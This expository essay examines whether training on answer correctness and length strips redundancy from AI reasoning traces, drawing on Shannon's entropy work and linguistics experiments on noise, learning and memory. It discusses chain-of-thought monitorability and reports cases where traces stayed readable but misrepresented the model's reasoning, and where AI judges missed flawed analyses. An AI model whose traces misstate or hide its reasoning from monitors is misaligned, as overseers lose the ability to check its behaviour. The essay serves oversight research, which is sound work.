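# Does Optimization Strip Redundancy from AI Reasoning Traces or Preserve It?

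## What redundancy in a reasoning trace is, and why it bears on legibility

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes for itself before answering. Redundancy is the part of a text that a reader could supply without seeing it, such as the end of a stock phrase, a verb ending that repeats what the subject already shows, or a sum worked out twice. Ordinary prose has a lot of it. Traces start out close to ordinary prose because models learn to write from human text, but developers then train the models further on whether their answers are right. How this training affects the wording matters to the people who oversee these systems, because they now rely on reading the traces.

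### How a model writes a trace

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, which becomes the input to the next pass.

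Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks in which each pass runs through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps of reasoning, each depending on the one before, fit into a single pass. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, because a result from a high layer can get back to the low layers only as a written token. The paper describes the trace as working memory, and Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, compares it to scratch paper. Someone multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 can write down the first partial product, 17,468, instead of holding it in mind. How much reasoning fits into one pass depends on the design, however. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026)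 cites press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" architecture that allows more reasoning without the trace, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of human writing. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes later and makes whole responses more likely when an automatic check finds the answer correct. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) writes the core of the reward as 1[correct(y)], which equals 1 if the response y has the right answer and 0 if not. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem and three are correct. In a common version of the method, those three score above the group's average, so the update raises the probability of every token in them, including the trace, and lowers the probability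 of the tokens in the other five. No one grades the prose, so a clumsy phrase in a correct response gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Some developers also deduct from the reward for each token used, which penalizes wordiness but not obscurity.

Developers leave the prose of a reasoning trace ungraded partly as a matter of policy. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a trace for its style or for inoffensive content might make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats this risk in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) as one consideration among several, which a safety method that grades the reasoning itself might one day outweigh. Even when the trace is ungraded, training the answers to please people can alter it, because the same weights produce both.

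### Shannon's estimate for English

Information theory puts a number on redundancy. The surprisal of a symbol is −log2(p), where p is its probability given what came before. A symbol with one chance in eight carries 3 bits, and a certain one carries none. Entropy, H, is the average surprisal, or the average number of bits needed to specify the next symbol. It reaches its maximum, H_max, when every symbol is equally likely whatever the context. Statistical redundancy is the share of that capacity which predictability leaves unused:

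R = 1 − H / H_max

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English with a guessing game. A person guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, was told the correct one, then guessed the next, and so on. One subject guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly and missed mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where a text can continue in more ways. In a longer version, the subject kept guessing until they got each letter right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, they needed one guess in 80 of 100 cases and two guesses in another 7.

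Write q_i for the share of letters that took i guesses. Shannon proved that, for the best possible guesser,

Σ i (q_i − q_(i+1)) log2(i) ≤ H ≤ −Σ q_i log2(q_i)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the guess numbers, which is low when nearly all of them are ones. The left-hand side is the least entropy that a language with those guess frequencies could have. For the subject with 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. An alphabet of 27 symbols, counting the space, allows up to log2(27) = 4.75 bits per symbol, so the redundancy lies between 1 − 1.3/4.75 and 1 − 0.6/4.75, or roughly 73 to 87 percent. The bounds come from few samples and a human guesser rather than an ideal one. Shannon was reasonably confident of them apart from sampling error, and noted that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry are generally harder to guess.

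Language models train on essentially the same guessing game, so they are well suited to repeating it. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models over web text and got entropy estimates within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. The estimates kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, so some of the predictability of English comes from very far back in the text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured an entropy of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token across 925 Reddit stories. With three or four characters per token, that is again about one bit per character.

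### Redundant for whom?

Text that is 80 percent redundant may still become unreadable if an editor deletes four letters in five. In Shannon's illustration, he replaced every letter that a reader guessed correctly with a dash, which reduced "reading lamp on the desk" to little more than a few capitals in a row of dashes. The reduced text contains all the information of the original, but only an "identical twin" of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same places, could recover it. Other readers would need to see letters that the guesser could predict.

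The nearest thing to the twin for a reasoning trace is the model that wrote it, while a person or a smaller model is a different reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models increasingly long portions of traces from 12 reasoning models and counted how often the small models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate and least repetitive of the 12, ranked eleventh in how much its traces helped. Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose traces were among the most repetitive, ranked first. But Qwen3-4B, whose traces were the most repetitive, ranked only sixth, so repetition alone does not explain how much a trace helped the small models.

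### Statistical redundancy, redundancy of form, redundancy of content

The word "redundancy" covers three things that can change independently. Statistical redundancy is the quantity R above, and every token contributes to it by being more or less predictable. Redundancy of form consists of words, endings, spaces and punctuation that could go without loss of the message. Redundancy of content is restating, re-deriving or checking something the trace already contains. Here is an invented trace for a simple problem, in which pens come in packs of three, a pack costs 2 pounds, and somebody wants 12 pens:

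> *Okay, so* 12 pens *is* 12 / 3 = `4` packs. Each pack *costs* 2 pounds, *so that makes* 4 × 2 = `8` pounds. **Let me check that: 4 packs hold 12 pens, and 4 times 2 pounds is 8 pounds.**

Italics mark redundancy of form. Without those words, the trace reads like rough notes but keeps its meaning. Bold marks redundancy of content, here a check that repeats the working in grammatical English. The two numbers in code type are the clearest examples of statistical redundancy. A good predictor might give the 8 a probability of 0.99, which is a surprisal of about 0.01 bits. The word "packs" might have a surprisal of 2 bits, because "sets" or "bundles" would also have fit.

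Yet the 8 is the answer, and although it is predictable, a reader who cannot do the multiplication needs it. This hardly matters for 4 × 2, but the product of 8,734 and 6,892 is just as fully determined by what precedes it, and few people could fill it in.

Dropping the italic words shortens the trace and probably raises the average surprisal of the remaining tokens, because the dropped words were mostly easy to guess. If the model adds three more checks, the trace gets longer and more predictable. Because both can happen at once, a trace may grow longer while its sentences become more clipped, so token count is poor evidence about either kind of redundancy.

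### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a person or another model can follow a trace. Davies and Bearman propose scoring it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model assigns the score after calibration against human raters. The score does not measure whether the reasoning is correct.

Faithfulness is a relation between the trace and the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly. The network's internal activations must encode the content of a step, and that encoding must help cause the output. This is hard to establish, and many researchers use a behavioural substitute. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measure how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. If the observer's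 accuracy is a_no without the trace and a_cot with it, their measure is (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no), the fraction of the possible improvement that the trace provides.

Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from a trace and other evidence what the model is doing, for instance whether it is cheating on a task or has let a user's opinion sway its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers proxies for two aspects of it, legibility and coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the output). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the two, so a trace that scores 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage gets only 2. Monitorability also depends on the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor was better at judging a strong model's behaviour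 when the monitor could use more computation.

In practice, trace length and faithfulness do not always move together. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer shorter responses, which cut its traces by 65 percent to around 350 tokens, and its score on their faithfulness measure rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent. A version of Olmo3-7B trained to aim for a stated length wrote traces nearly three times as long as those, but its faithfulness score fell 18 points from its starting level. Most of the losses in the study came from models answering less consistently, which no trace could make up for, rather than from the missing words.

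A fluent trace can also misrepresent how the model reaches its answer. When the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records, its answers almost always followed glucose levels, and its traces named glucose. After one form of length training, the traces were just as readable and still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor for prediabetic patients, but the model answered yes for those patients only about half the time. The faithfulness measure on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent.

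In a case from Li and colleagues, a model wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program overrun its memory buffer. All three AI judges accepted this argument, even though they had the code, the trace and the reference answer. The argument is wrong because the functions in question all stop at the same null character. Across three models, these judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The trace may still have been faithful, since a model can write down the same bad reasoning it used.

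Legibility therefore does not guarantee oversight. Google DeepMind, quoted by Davies and Bearman, calls the traces of Gemini 4 Argon "legible" but finds the model "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones. Still, a monitor gains little from a faithful trace that it cannot parse, and some released models have already produced passages that people struggle to read. Redundancy bears on oversight because much of what a model could leave out helps an outside reader follow the trace.

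### The question and two predictions

Reinforcement learning rewards a trace for the answer it leads to, and a length penalty lowers that reward with every token. Does training this way remove the redundancy that keeps a trace readable, or preserve it?

One prediction is that optimization will remove redundancy from reasoning traces, because a trace has no listener and English, in Andresen's words, is "full of redundancy and ambiguity that waste tokens". Traces should then become denser and harder for outsiders to follow as training continues, especially if it penalizes token use.

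The rival prediction is that much of the redundancy stays, because the model has to use its own trace as input and pretraining gives it what Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior", though they also warn of drift. Traces should then remain recognisable prose and lose mainly the words that help neither a human reader nor the model.

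## Evidence from linguistics: redundancy as protection against noise

Whether training strips redundancy from a trace depends partly on whether the redundancy is useful there. Linguists have asked the same question about human language, and their simplest answer is that redundancy protects against noise. Speakers make slips, cafés are loud and attention wanders, so the sentence a listener hears may differ from the one the speaker meant.

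Engineers protect messages from noise by adding symbols according to a rule called a channel code. Suppose a line flips one bit in ten. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver goes with the majority, the receiver gets a bit wrong only when at least two of the three copies flip. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. This lowers the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent but triples the length of the message. A sentence can also repeat information without repeating every word. In "three linguists were talking", the numeral, the noun ending and the verb all show that there was more than one linguist.

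### Inferring the intended sentence

On the noisy-channel account, a listener works back from the sentence they perceived, s_p, to the sentence the speaker intended, s_i. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) states the inference as Bayes' rule:

P(s_i | s_p) ∝ P(s_p | s_i) × P(s_i)

P(s_i) is the prior, or how likely anyone is to say the intended sentence s_i, given the language and how the world works. P(s_p | s_i) is the likelihood that noise would turn s_i into the perceived sentence s_p.

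Take the sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter." Read literally, the candle receives the daughter. But the speaker may have said "The mother gave the candle to the daughter", and the "to" got lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people express the sensible meaning 1,000 times as often as the absurd one, and that a "to" goes missing once in 1,000 times. A sentence otherwise nearly always arrives intact. The relative weights are then:

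- literal reading: 1 × 1 = 1
- dropped "to": 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

The listener should consider the two readings equally likely. If words go missing three times as often, the sensible reading has a weight of 3 and a probability of 75 percent. If instead the speaker often says absurd things, so that the prior favours the sensible reading by only 100 to 1, its probability drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the sensible reading requires two missing words, its weight is 1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.001, and the listener should take the sentence literally.

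An added word is harder to explain as noise than a missing one. Turning "The mother gave the daughter the candle" into "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" requires inserting "to", out of the whole vocabulary, in the right place, whereas a deletion only requires removing one of the few words already there.

### Testing the account with implausible sentences

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested these predictions on readers. They wrote implausible sentences by swapping roles and asked a question after each to check how readers had understood it. For the candle sentence, they asked whether the daughter received something. Readers who relied on plausibility would answer "yes", while those who followed the grammar would answer "no".

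The sentences differed in how many edits separated them from a sensible alternative. The candle sentence needs one. "The ball kicked the girl" needs two, because both "was" and "by" must have dropped out of "The ball was kicked by the girl". In the basic version, each participant read 10 implausible sentences among 70 plausible ones. To raise the apparent noise, the experimenters put errors into 30 of the 60 filler sentences, such as a missing function word or two words in the wrong order. In another version, they raised the share of implausible sentences from one in eight to five in sixteen. Gibson (2016), in *Language processing over a noisy channel*, gives the results:

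| Sentences | Literal readings |
|---|---|
| Two edits from a sensible alternative | 93.4% |
| One edit: a word must have been added | 66.1% |
| One edit: a word must have dropped out | 46.0% |
| One edit, both kinds together | 56.1% |
| One edit, with errors in the fillers | 42.7% |
| One edit, with more implausible sentences | 72.6% |

All the differences go in the predicted direction, and they also show how redundancy of form protects a message. If the passive "The ball was kicked by the girl" loses either "was" or "by", a reader can tell that something is missing. Both words must be lost before it becomes a different well-formed sentence. But "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" has only "to" as a marker. Without that word, the sentence is still grammatical but means something different, and a reader can recover the original meaning only by using knowledge about mothers and candles.

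Researchers dispute what produces the non-literal readings. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference* (2025) reviews the rival explanations. One is that people make mistakes in getting from a sentence's form to its meaning. Another is that they understand the sentence correctly but go wrong afterwards, when the experimental task makes them use what they understood. Neither obviously predicts that errors in unrelated filler sentences would change how people read the candle sentence, though such errors might also change how people approach the questions.

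Brain recordings provide evidence that depends less on comprehension questions. Gibson describes an experiment in which 24 people read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing…" and only occasionally answered a question. When the last word was "antidote", an easy mistake for "anecdote", the recordings showed a P600, a voltage change that peaks roughly 600 milliseconds after a word. When it was "hearse", which no likely mistake would produce, they did not. The experimenters interpret the P600 as a sign that the reader is correcting the input, which would mean that correction begins while people are still reading.

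Listeners also adjust for who is speaking. In another experiment Gibson reports, people heard implausible sentences from the same speaker with and without a foreign accent. The accent made them about 20 percent more willing to assume a slip in sentences like the one about the candle, but made no significant difference for sentences two edits away from a sensible one.

The most direct evidence that a redundant word can prevent an error comes from sentence completion. People asked to complete "The key to the cabinets…" often continue with "were", but hardly anyone continues "The keys to the cabinet…" with "was". On the noisy-channel account, this is because "key" could easily be "keys" with its ending lost, but "keys" is unlikely to be "key" with an ending added. According to Gibson, the error becomes rare when the opening is "A key to the cabinets…". The noun already shows that there is only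 one key, so "a" is redundant, but it gives people a second cue to the number.

### Ramscar's objection to channel codes

Ramscar (2019), in *Source codes in human communication*, doubts that redundancy in human language is comparable to redundancy in engineered codes. Engineers separate the source code, which turns messages into symbols as compactly as possible, from the channel code, which then adds redundancy to protect against noise. Because they design both, they know exactly how much redundancy they have added. No one has a full description of the source code of a human language, so in Ramscar's view there is no baseline for measuring the language's redundancy.

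Shannon's theory is also hard to apply to language because it assumes that sender and receiver share the whole code, and speakers do not. In any large sample of text, about 100 common words make up half of the text, and roughly half of the many rare words occur only once. Everyone therefore keeps meeting new words, and no two people have learned from the same sample. Ramscar still uses information theory and argues that systems of personal names fit its predictions closely, but holds that most comparisons between languages and codes do not address how speakers come to share a code.

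This is a good reason not to treat Shannon's estimate for English as a measure of error protection, since some of the predictability he measured may not protect against errors. The objection applies less to the experiments on dropped words, which require only that readers' expectations overlap with writers' enough for readers to restore the missing words. The results show that they often do. A language model reading its own trace is the nearest thing to Shannon's identical twin, and it comes much closer to sharing a code with itself than two people do with each other.

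### How often grammar repeats what the words already show

If grammar works as a backup, it should often repeat what a listener could work out without it. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens for information about who did what to whom. English shows these roles mainly by word order, while Russian relies on case endings, which mark a noun as subject or object.

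The experimenters reduced clauses from real texts to a verb and two nouns, removed any endings that would reveal the answer, and shuffled the nouns. Participants saw something like "chewed, bone, dog" and had to click on the noun doing the action. In four English experiments with 329 participants in the final analysis, average accuracy was between 88 and 90 percent. Another 79 participants averaged 86.7 percent in Russian. Although the two languages mark who is acting on whom very differently, participants could identify the actor from word meanings alone about equally well in both.

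To cover more languages, Mahowald and colleagues used 42 collections of grammatically annotated text in 30 languages from eight families. They represented each word as a list of 300 numbers from fastText, a set of word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They then trained a small neural network to predict which of a verb's two nouns was the subject, using the 900 numbers for the three words. Its median accuracy was 87 percent. The lowest scores, 65 and 68 percent, were for Chinese, possibly because fastText builds its vectors from sequences of characters, which suits Chinese less well. The words kept their endings, which gave the network extra information in languages with case, but the advantage was modest. Accuracy averaged 89 percent in those languages and 82 percent in languages without case.

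Grammar is therefore necessary for telling subject from object in at most 10 to 15 percent of these clauses. The true share is probably lower, since real listeners also have the rest of the conversation. The experiment left out clauses with pronouns, which made up 85 percent of the English sample, and many English pronouns have different subject and object forms, such as "I" and "me". Including these clauses, Mahowald and colleagues estimate that English word order is redundant about 95 percent of the time. But these figures apply only to subjects and objects, and working out the full structure of a long sentence without grammar would be much harder.

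The remaining clauses are important despite being few. Some describe events in which either person could have been the one acting, as in "Ray helped Lu", and people often talk about other people. Others describe something unlikely, such as a man biting a dog. A listener who relied on word meanings alone would misunderstand these, because only the grammar shows who bit whom.

Word order can do this only if speakers stick to it even when they don't need it. Mahowald and colleagues imagine a language in which the subject comes first 70 percent of the time and the object comes first otherwise. Suppose dogs bite men 100 times as often as men bite dogs. When a listener hears "man bit dog", the weight for a biting man is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and the weight for a biting dog is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the listener should be about 98 percent sure that the dog bit the man. A speaker of this language could hardly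 use word order to report that a man bit a dog. If the subject always comes first, the weight for a biting dog falls to zero, apart from slips. On this argument, the fixed order in "the dog chewed the bone" adds nothing to that sentence, but following it there keeps word order reliable for the sentences that depend on it.

An average score can easily hide the loss of a rule that matters in only a few cases. Mahowald and colleagues make this point about language models, noting that some models trained on text with scrambled word order do only a few percentage points worse than ordinary ones on many language tasks. Such a small gap is unsurprising if word order settles the meaning in only a small share of cases, and the models would be expected to fail in those cases.

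### Putting markers where they are needed

Case markers can be reliable without appearing everywhere. Spanish puts "a" before specific human objects but not before most others. A human object is easy to mistake for the subject, so a marker helps most there. Many languages have a similar pattern. *Language learners restructure their input to facilitate efficient communication* (Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport, 2012) tested whether learners would create such a pattern on their own.

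The researchers taught English speakers a miniature language of 8 verbs and 15 nouns over four days, using short videos with spoken descriptions. The verb came last, and the subject came before the object in 60 percent of sentences and after it in the rest. In the first experiment, the syllable "kah" followed 60 percent of objects, and it was equally common after people and things. All the subjects were human, so a sentence with a human object and no "kah" was ambiguous. Learners who heard such a sentence correctly identified the doer 53 percent of the time, no better than chance. With "kah", they were right 88 percent of the time.

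When the learners described new videos, they added "kah" to human objects more often than to inanimate ones, although nothing in their lessons had favoured this. They also used it more when the object came first, the less common order, even though in their lessons it had appeared more often when the subject came first. English has no such optional marker on nouns, so the habit could not have come from their own language.

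The second experiment tested whether people get more markers simply because they attract more attention than things. It moved "kah" to subjects, where the surprising case is an inanimate one. At first the learners marked human subjects more, as expected if attention were the cause, but by the last day they marked inanimate subjects more. The pattern is less clear than in the first experiment, and natural languages are also less consistent about marking subjects than objects.

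A learner who wanted only to be understood could have marked every noun. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that very few did, and see this as a sign that learners weigh clarity against effort. That fits the first experiment, in which two of the 25 learners marked everything, but in the second, seven of 29 did, about a quarter. The analyses of which nouns learners marked excluded these people, so the balance between clarity and effort describes most learners but not all.

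### Redundancy as historical residue

Natural languages often require markers that careful speakers would not otherwise add, and grammatical gender is the standard example. In *Grammatical gender and linguistic complexity* (2019), Di Garbo, Olsson and Wälchli report the view, which they trace to the linguist Peter Trudgill, that gender is "historical junk" with no obvious function. On this view, some redundancy is left over from earlier stages of a language, and children learn it because adults use it.

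Leufkens (2020), in *A functionalist typology of redundancy*, distinguishes purposeful redundancy, as when a speaker adds a second negative for emphasis, from accidental redundancy. For example, English requires a past tense ending, so a speaker who adds "yesterday" to be more precise also marks the past twice. In a sample of 50 languages, all 25 that had tense marking and enough data allowed this combination, but only 18 of the 44 languages with a plural marker on nouns allowed it after a numeral such as "three". Leufkens attributes this difference to the fact that plural markers are optional in many languages, while past tense markers are nearly always obligatory. In Imbabura Quechua, where the plural marker is optional, speakers prefer to leave it out after a numeral because they feel it is redundant.

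This suggests that people drop some redundancy when the grammar allows it. Obligatory redundancy may still be useful, since Leufkens recorded only effects that grammars describe or speakers can report, and left out any benefit for processing or learning. For example, even if no one would choose to add a past tense ending, it can help a listener who misses the word "yesterday" understand that the sentence is about the past.

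Grammatical gender may be less arbitrary than the residue view implies. Enger (2024) points out in *Gender, meaning and arbitrariness* that very few Norwegian nouns for people are neuter, and that the form of many other nouns predicts their gender. But a marker can have meaning and still be unnecessary, so these patterns do not show that gender protects against noise.

If a marker is only residue, a model uses it in its reasoning trace because human writers do, and training could remove it without making the answers less accurate. If the marker guards against errors that the model also makes when it reads its own trace, removing it should lower accuracy, perhaps only in the rare cases where nothing else in the text gives the same information.

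## Evidence from linguistics: redundancy as an aid to learning and processing

Protection against noise is only one possible reason for redundancy in language. Keogh and Lupyan (2024) find the extent of redundancy puzzling, because speakers tend to shorten or omit whatever is predictable. They list possible explanations, including that redundancy helps people, especially young children, learn a language and helps listeners process speech in real time. Redundancy could provide both benefits even if every message arrived intact.

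### Two cues to the same meaning

Tal and Arnon (2022), in *Redundancy can benefit learning*, tested the first explanation by teaching Hebrew-speaking adults and children a small language with object-subject-verb word order. For half of the learners, word order was the only sign of who did what. The other half also heard the syllable "pazz" after every object. This syllable was redundant because the order never changed, and it gave these learners one more thing to learn. The nouns and verbs were Hebrew words, with an added ending on the nouns, so mainly the grammar was new.

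After a few example sentences, the learners had to choose the picture that matched a sentence. *Redundancy can hinder adult L2 grammar learning* (2024), a study of second-language (L2) learners, reports that children aged seven to nine were right 65 percent of the time with word order alone and 91 percent when the redundant marker "pazz" was added. When the children described pictures themselves, the gap was smaller (69 against 82 percent) and not statistically significant. Adults did well with or without the marker, with no significant difference between the two. These results do not establish that only children benefit, because an analysis of both age groups together found an advantage for the redundant language and no significant difference in its size between children and adults. The adults may have had little room to improve.

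Learners in the 2024 study had a harder task. English-speaking adults learned ten invented words and a verb-object-subject order, then chose between two animated scenes with the roles reversed. In the last quarter of the test, the 28 learners who had only word order were right 77 percent of the time. The 30 whose nouns also had endings, "-i" for subjects and "-o" for objects, were right 62.7 percent of the time. Another 30 learners heard "pazz" after objects instead of these endings and were right 76.4 percent of the time. The redundant cue lowered accuracy when it was a single vowel and made almost no difference when it was easy to notice, although the switch to "pazz" also cut the number of markers from two to one.

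Redundancy may help most when learners have to generalize to new cases. Tal, Smith and Culbertson (2024), in *Agreement marking can benefit child learners*, taught 56 English-speaking children, about six years old, a language with two noun classes, each with its own ending. For some of the children, the word for "two" repeated the noun's ending, as in "mibipo dupo", while the others heard "mibipo du". The repetition made no significant difference overall, but children who heard it were better at choosing the ending for new nouns. Similar work with adults found no such benefit.

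Children and adults may differ because adults can use their knowledge of the world to fill in what a sentence leaves out, whereas children depend more on the sentence itself. Adults may even drop redundant cues. *Redundancy can hinder adult L2 grammar learning* reviews an experiment in which English speakers learned a language with fixed word order and a redundant case marker in 67 percent of sentences. The learners tended to leave the marker out of their own sentences.

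### Passing a language from learner to learner

Learning also changes the language itself, because each generation learns from what the previous one said. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews two decades of research on this process, called iterated learning. In a 2008 experiment, random strings of syllables served as names for 27 scenes, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours making one of three movements. The first participant in a chain learned the names of half the scenes and then had to name all 27. The next participant learned half of those answers, and so on for ten generations in each of four chains. The languages became easier to learn, but only by losing words, and the final ones had as few as two.

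This happens because names that cover more scenes are more likely to reach the next learner. If the experimenters randomly pick which half of the scenes to teach, a name for a single scene has a 50 percent chance of being left out of the next participant's lessons. Even if everyone remembers perfectly, its chance of lasting five rounds is 1 in 32. A name that covers nine scenes is left out of a round less than once in 1,000 times, and a learner who extends it to similar scenes will often be right. Participants never had to work out which scene a name meant, so ambiguity caused no problems.

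In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) gave participants a reason to be clear. Two people learned the same language and then took turns naming a scene so that the other could pick it out from several. A new pair learned the names that one of them ended up using. The 12 scenes combined three shapes with four textures, and the languages developed one part for the shape and another for the texture. When the same pair continued throughout, the random names they had started with changed little. Those names already distinguished the scenes, and a pair with time to memorise all 12 had little to gain from a systematic language.

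An earlier simulation separates the two pressures completely. In Smith, Tamariz and Kirby's *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (2013), there are four meanings, each with two features that can be 0 or 1, and names of two letters. These are examples of three kinds of language:

| Kind of language | Name for 00 | Name for 01 | Name for 10 | Name for 11 |
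|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | aa | aa | aa | aa |
| Unsystematic | aa | ba | ab | bb |
| Systematic | aa | ab | ba | bb |

The simulated learners start with a preference for languages that have a short description. A second setting, γ, controls how strongly speakers avoid ambiguity by multiplying the weight of each name by (1/a)^γ, where a is the number of meanings in the current context that the name fits. With γ = 3, a name that fits two meanings has an eighth of the weight of a name that fits one. When new learners arrived in every generation, ambiguous languages took over if γ was 0, and most languages became systematic if γ was 3. When γ was 3 but the same pair of learners continued throughout, the initial unsystematic language persisted.

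A systematic language helps learners without making any message longer. Both languages here use two-letter names, and neither can drop a letter, because four meanings need all four two-letter strings. The redundancy is in the relation between names. Someone who knows that 01 is "ab" and 10 is "ba" in the systematic language can work out the other two names, whereas knowing two names in the unsystematic language is not enough to work out the others.

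Languages may not need new learners to become systematic, however. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had groups of four people talk in changing pairs about a growing set of meanings. Their languages became systematic without any newcomers. Raviv and colleagues agree that structure requires both a pressure for simplicity and a pressure for clarity, but argue that limited memory can create the pressure for simplicity. People who must agree on an ever longer list of names cannot easily memorise each one separately.

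A drawing experiment that Kirby describes also points to memory. Each participant copied an abstract drawing made by the previous participant. Copying errors changed the drawings in every chain, but the drawings became simpler only when participants drew from memory. They stayed as complex when participants could see the drawing they were copying. Memory can also create reusable parts in sequences that communicate nothing. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (Cornish, Dale and colleagues, 2017), each person learned a set of meaningless sequences, and the next person learned the sequences that person recalled. The sets developed statistical properties like those of language.

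### Keeping up with speech

Memory limits even listeners who know the language perfectly. Christiansen and Chater call this limit the "now-or-never" bottleneck in their 2016 article of that name. They argue that new speech quickly overwrites old speech in memory, so listeners must immediately compress what they hear. Listeners group sounds into words and words into phrases, passing each chunk up to a level where it lasts a little longer. They also predict what is coming, because they cannot go back to the original speech if they misinterpret it.

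On this account, a redundant cue can help a listener settle on the right interpretation sooner, or give them a second chance after the first cue has faded. But Christiansen and Chater think the bottleneck can also favour shorter forms, because it creates "a constant pressure towards reduction and erosion" (quoted in *A commentary on "The now-or-never bottleneck"*, 2015). Endress and Katzir (2016) question both the premise that listeners permanently lose whatever they do not process quickly and the consequences that Christiansen and Chater draw from it.

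A weaker premise has better support: information becomes harder to use as the distance grows. Readers take longer over "supervised" in "the administrator who the nurse who was from the clinic supervised" than in "the administrator who the nurse supervised". Hahn, Degen and Futrell (2021), in *Modeling Word and Morpheme Order in Natural Language as an Efficient Trade-Off*, describe this experiment and build a general theory around such effects. They assume that the difficulty of a word w_t depends on how surprising it is given m_t, which is what the listener still remembers:

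difficulty ∝ −log2 P(w_t | m_t)

Futrell (2023) splits this surprisal into the surprisal given the full context and the extra surprisal due to forgetting. Suppose a word has a probability of 1/4 given everything said so far. Its surprisal is 2 bits for a listener who remembers it all. A listener who has forgotten the subject of the sentence might give the word a probability of 1/16, which is a surprisal of 4 bits. The extra surprisal due to forgetting is then 2 bits.

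Listeners can lower their average surprisal by remembering more, but how much more depends on the language. If each word gives one bit of information about the next word, listeners need only one bit of memory, because they can discard each bit after one step. If each word instead gives one bit about the word five places later, they must hold five bits at once to get the same benefit. Languages should therefore place words that help predict each other close together. Hahn and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, assuming only that memory capacity is limited. In corpora of 54 languages, real word orders required less memory than the artificial grammars used for comparison.

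Repetition could help in the same way closeness does. A speaker who mentions the administrator again just before the verb saves the listener from remembering the first mention. But Hahn and colleagues tested word order, not repetition, and other work suggests that speakers often do better to leave repeats out. Kajikawa, Kubota and Oseki (2024), in *Is Structure Dependence Shaped for Efficient Communication?*, compared artificial languages that keep repeats, as in "Mary called John and Mary praised John", with languages that shorten this to "Mary called and praised John". They scored each language on how predictable its words were and how well a neural network could recover the sentence structure. Languages that shortened sentences along grammatical lines scored higher than both those that kept every repeat and those that deleted repeated words without regard to structure.

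### Why compact codes do not look like language

A limit on memory may also explain why languages have separate words at all. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, measure how much about the past of a sequence a predictor must use to predict its future. They call this predictive information, E:

E = Σ (h_n − h), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

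Here h_n is the average entropy of a symbol when the predictor sees the n − 1 symbols before it, and h is the value that h_n approaches as n grows. E is small when a few preceding symbols are enough to predict almost as well as possible. E differs from redundancy, since it is zero both for an endless string of one letter, which is completely redundant, and for a string of random letters, which is not redundant at all. In both cases, seeing earlier symbols does not improve prediction of the next one.

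In one simulation, the meanings were the outcomes of three weighted coin flips, and each outcome had a three-letter name. When each letter encoded one coin, E was 2 bits, just enough to keep track of one's place among the three letters and the gap after them. It was 2.17 bits in a language whose names had no such pattern. Among all unambiguous languages with three-letter names, only the systematic ones reached the minimum. The coins were independent, so no letter in these languages helped to predict another. When two of the coins were closely linked, the best language gave their joint outcome a single name. Real words often work like this. The features of a cat usually occur together, and "cat" names them all at once, with no part of the word standing for whiskers or paws.

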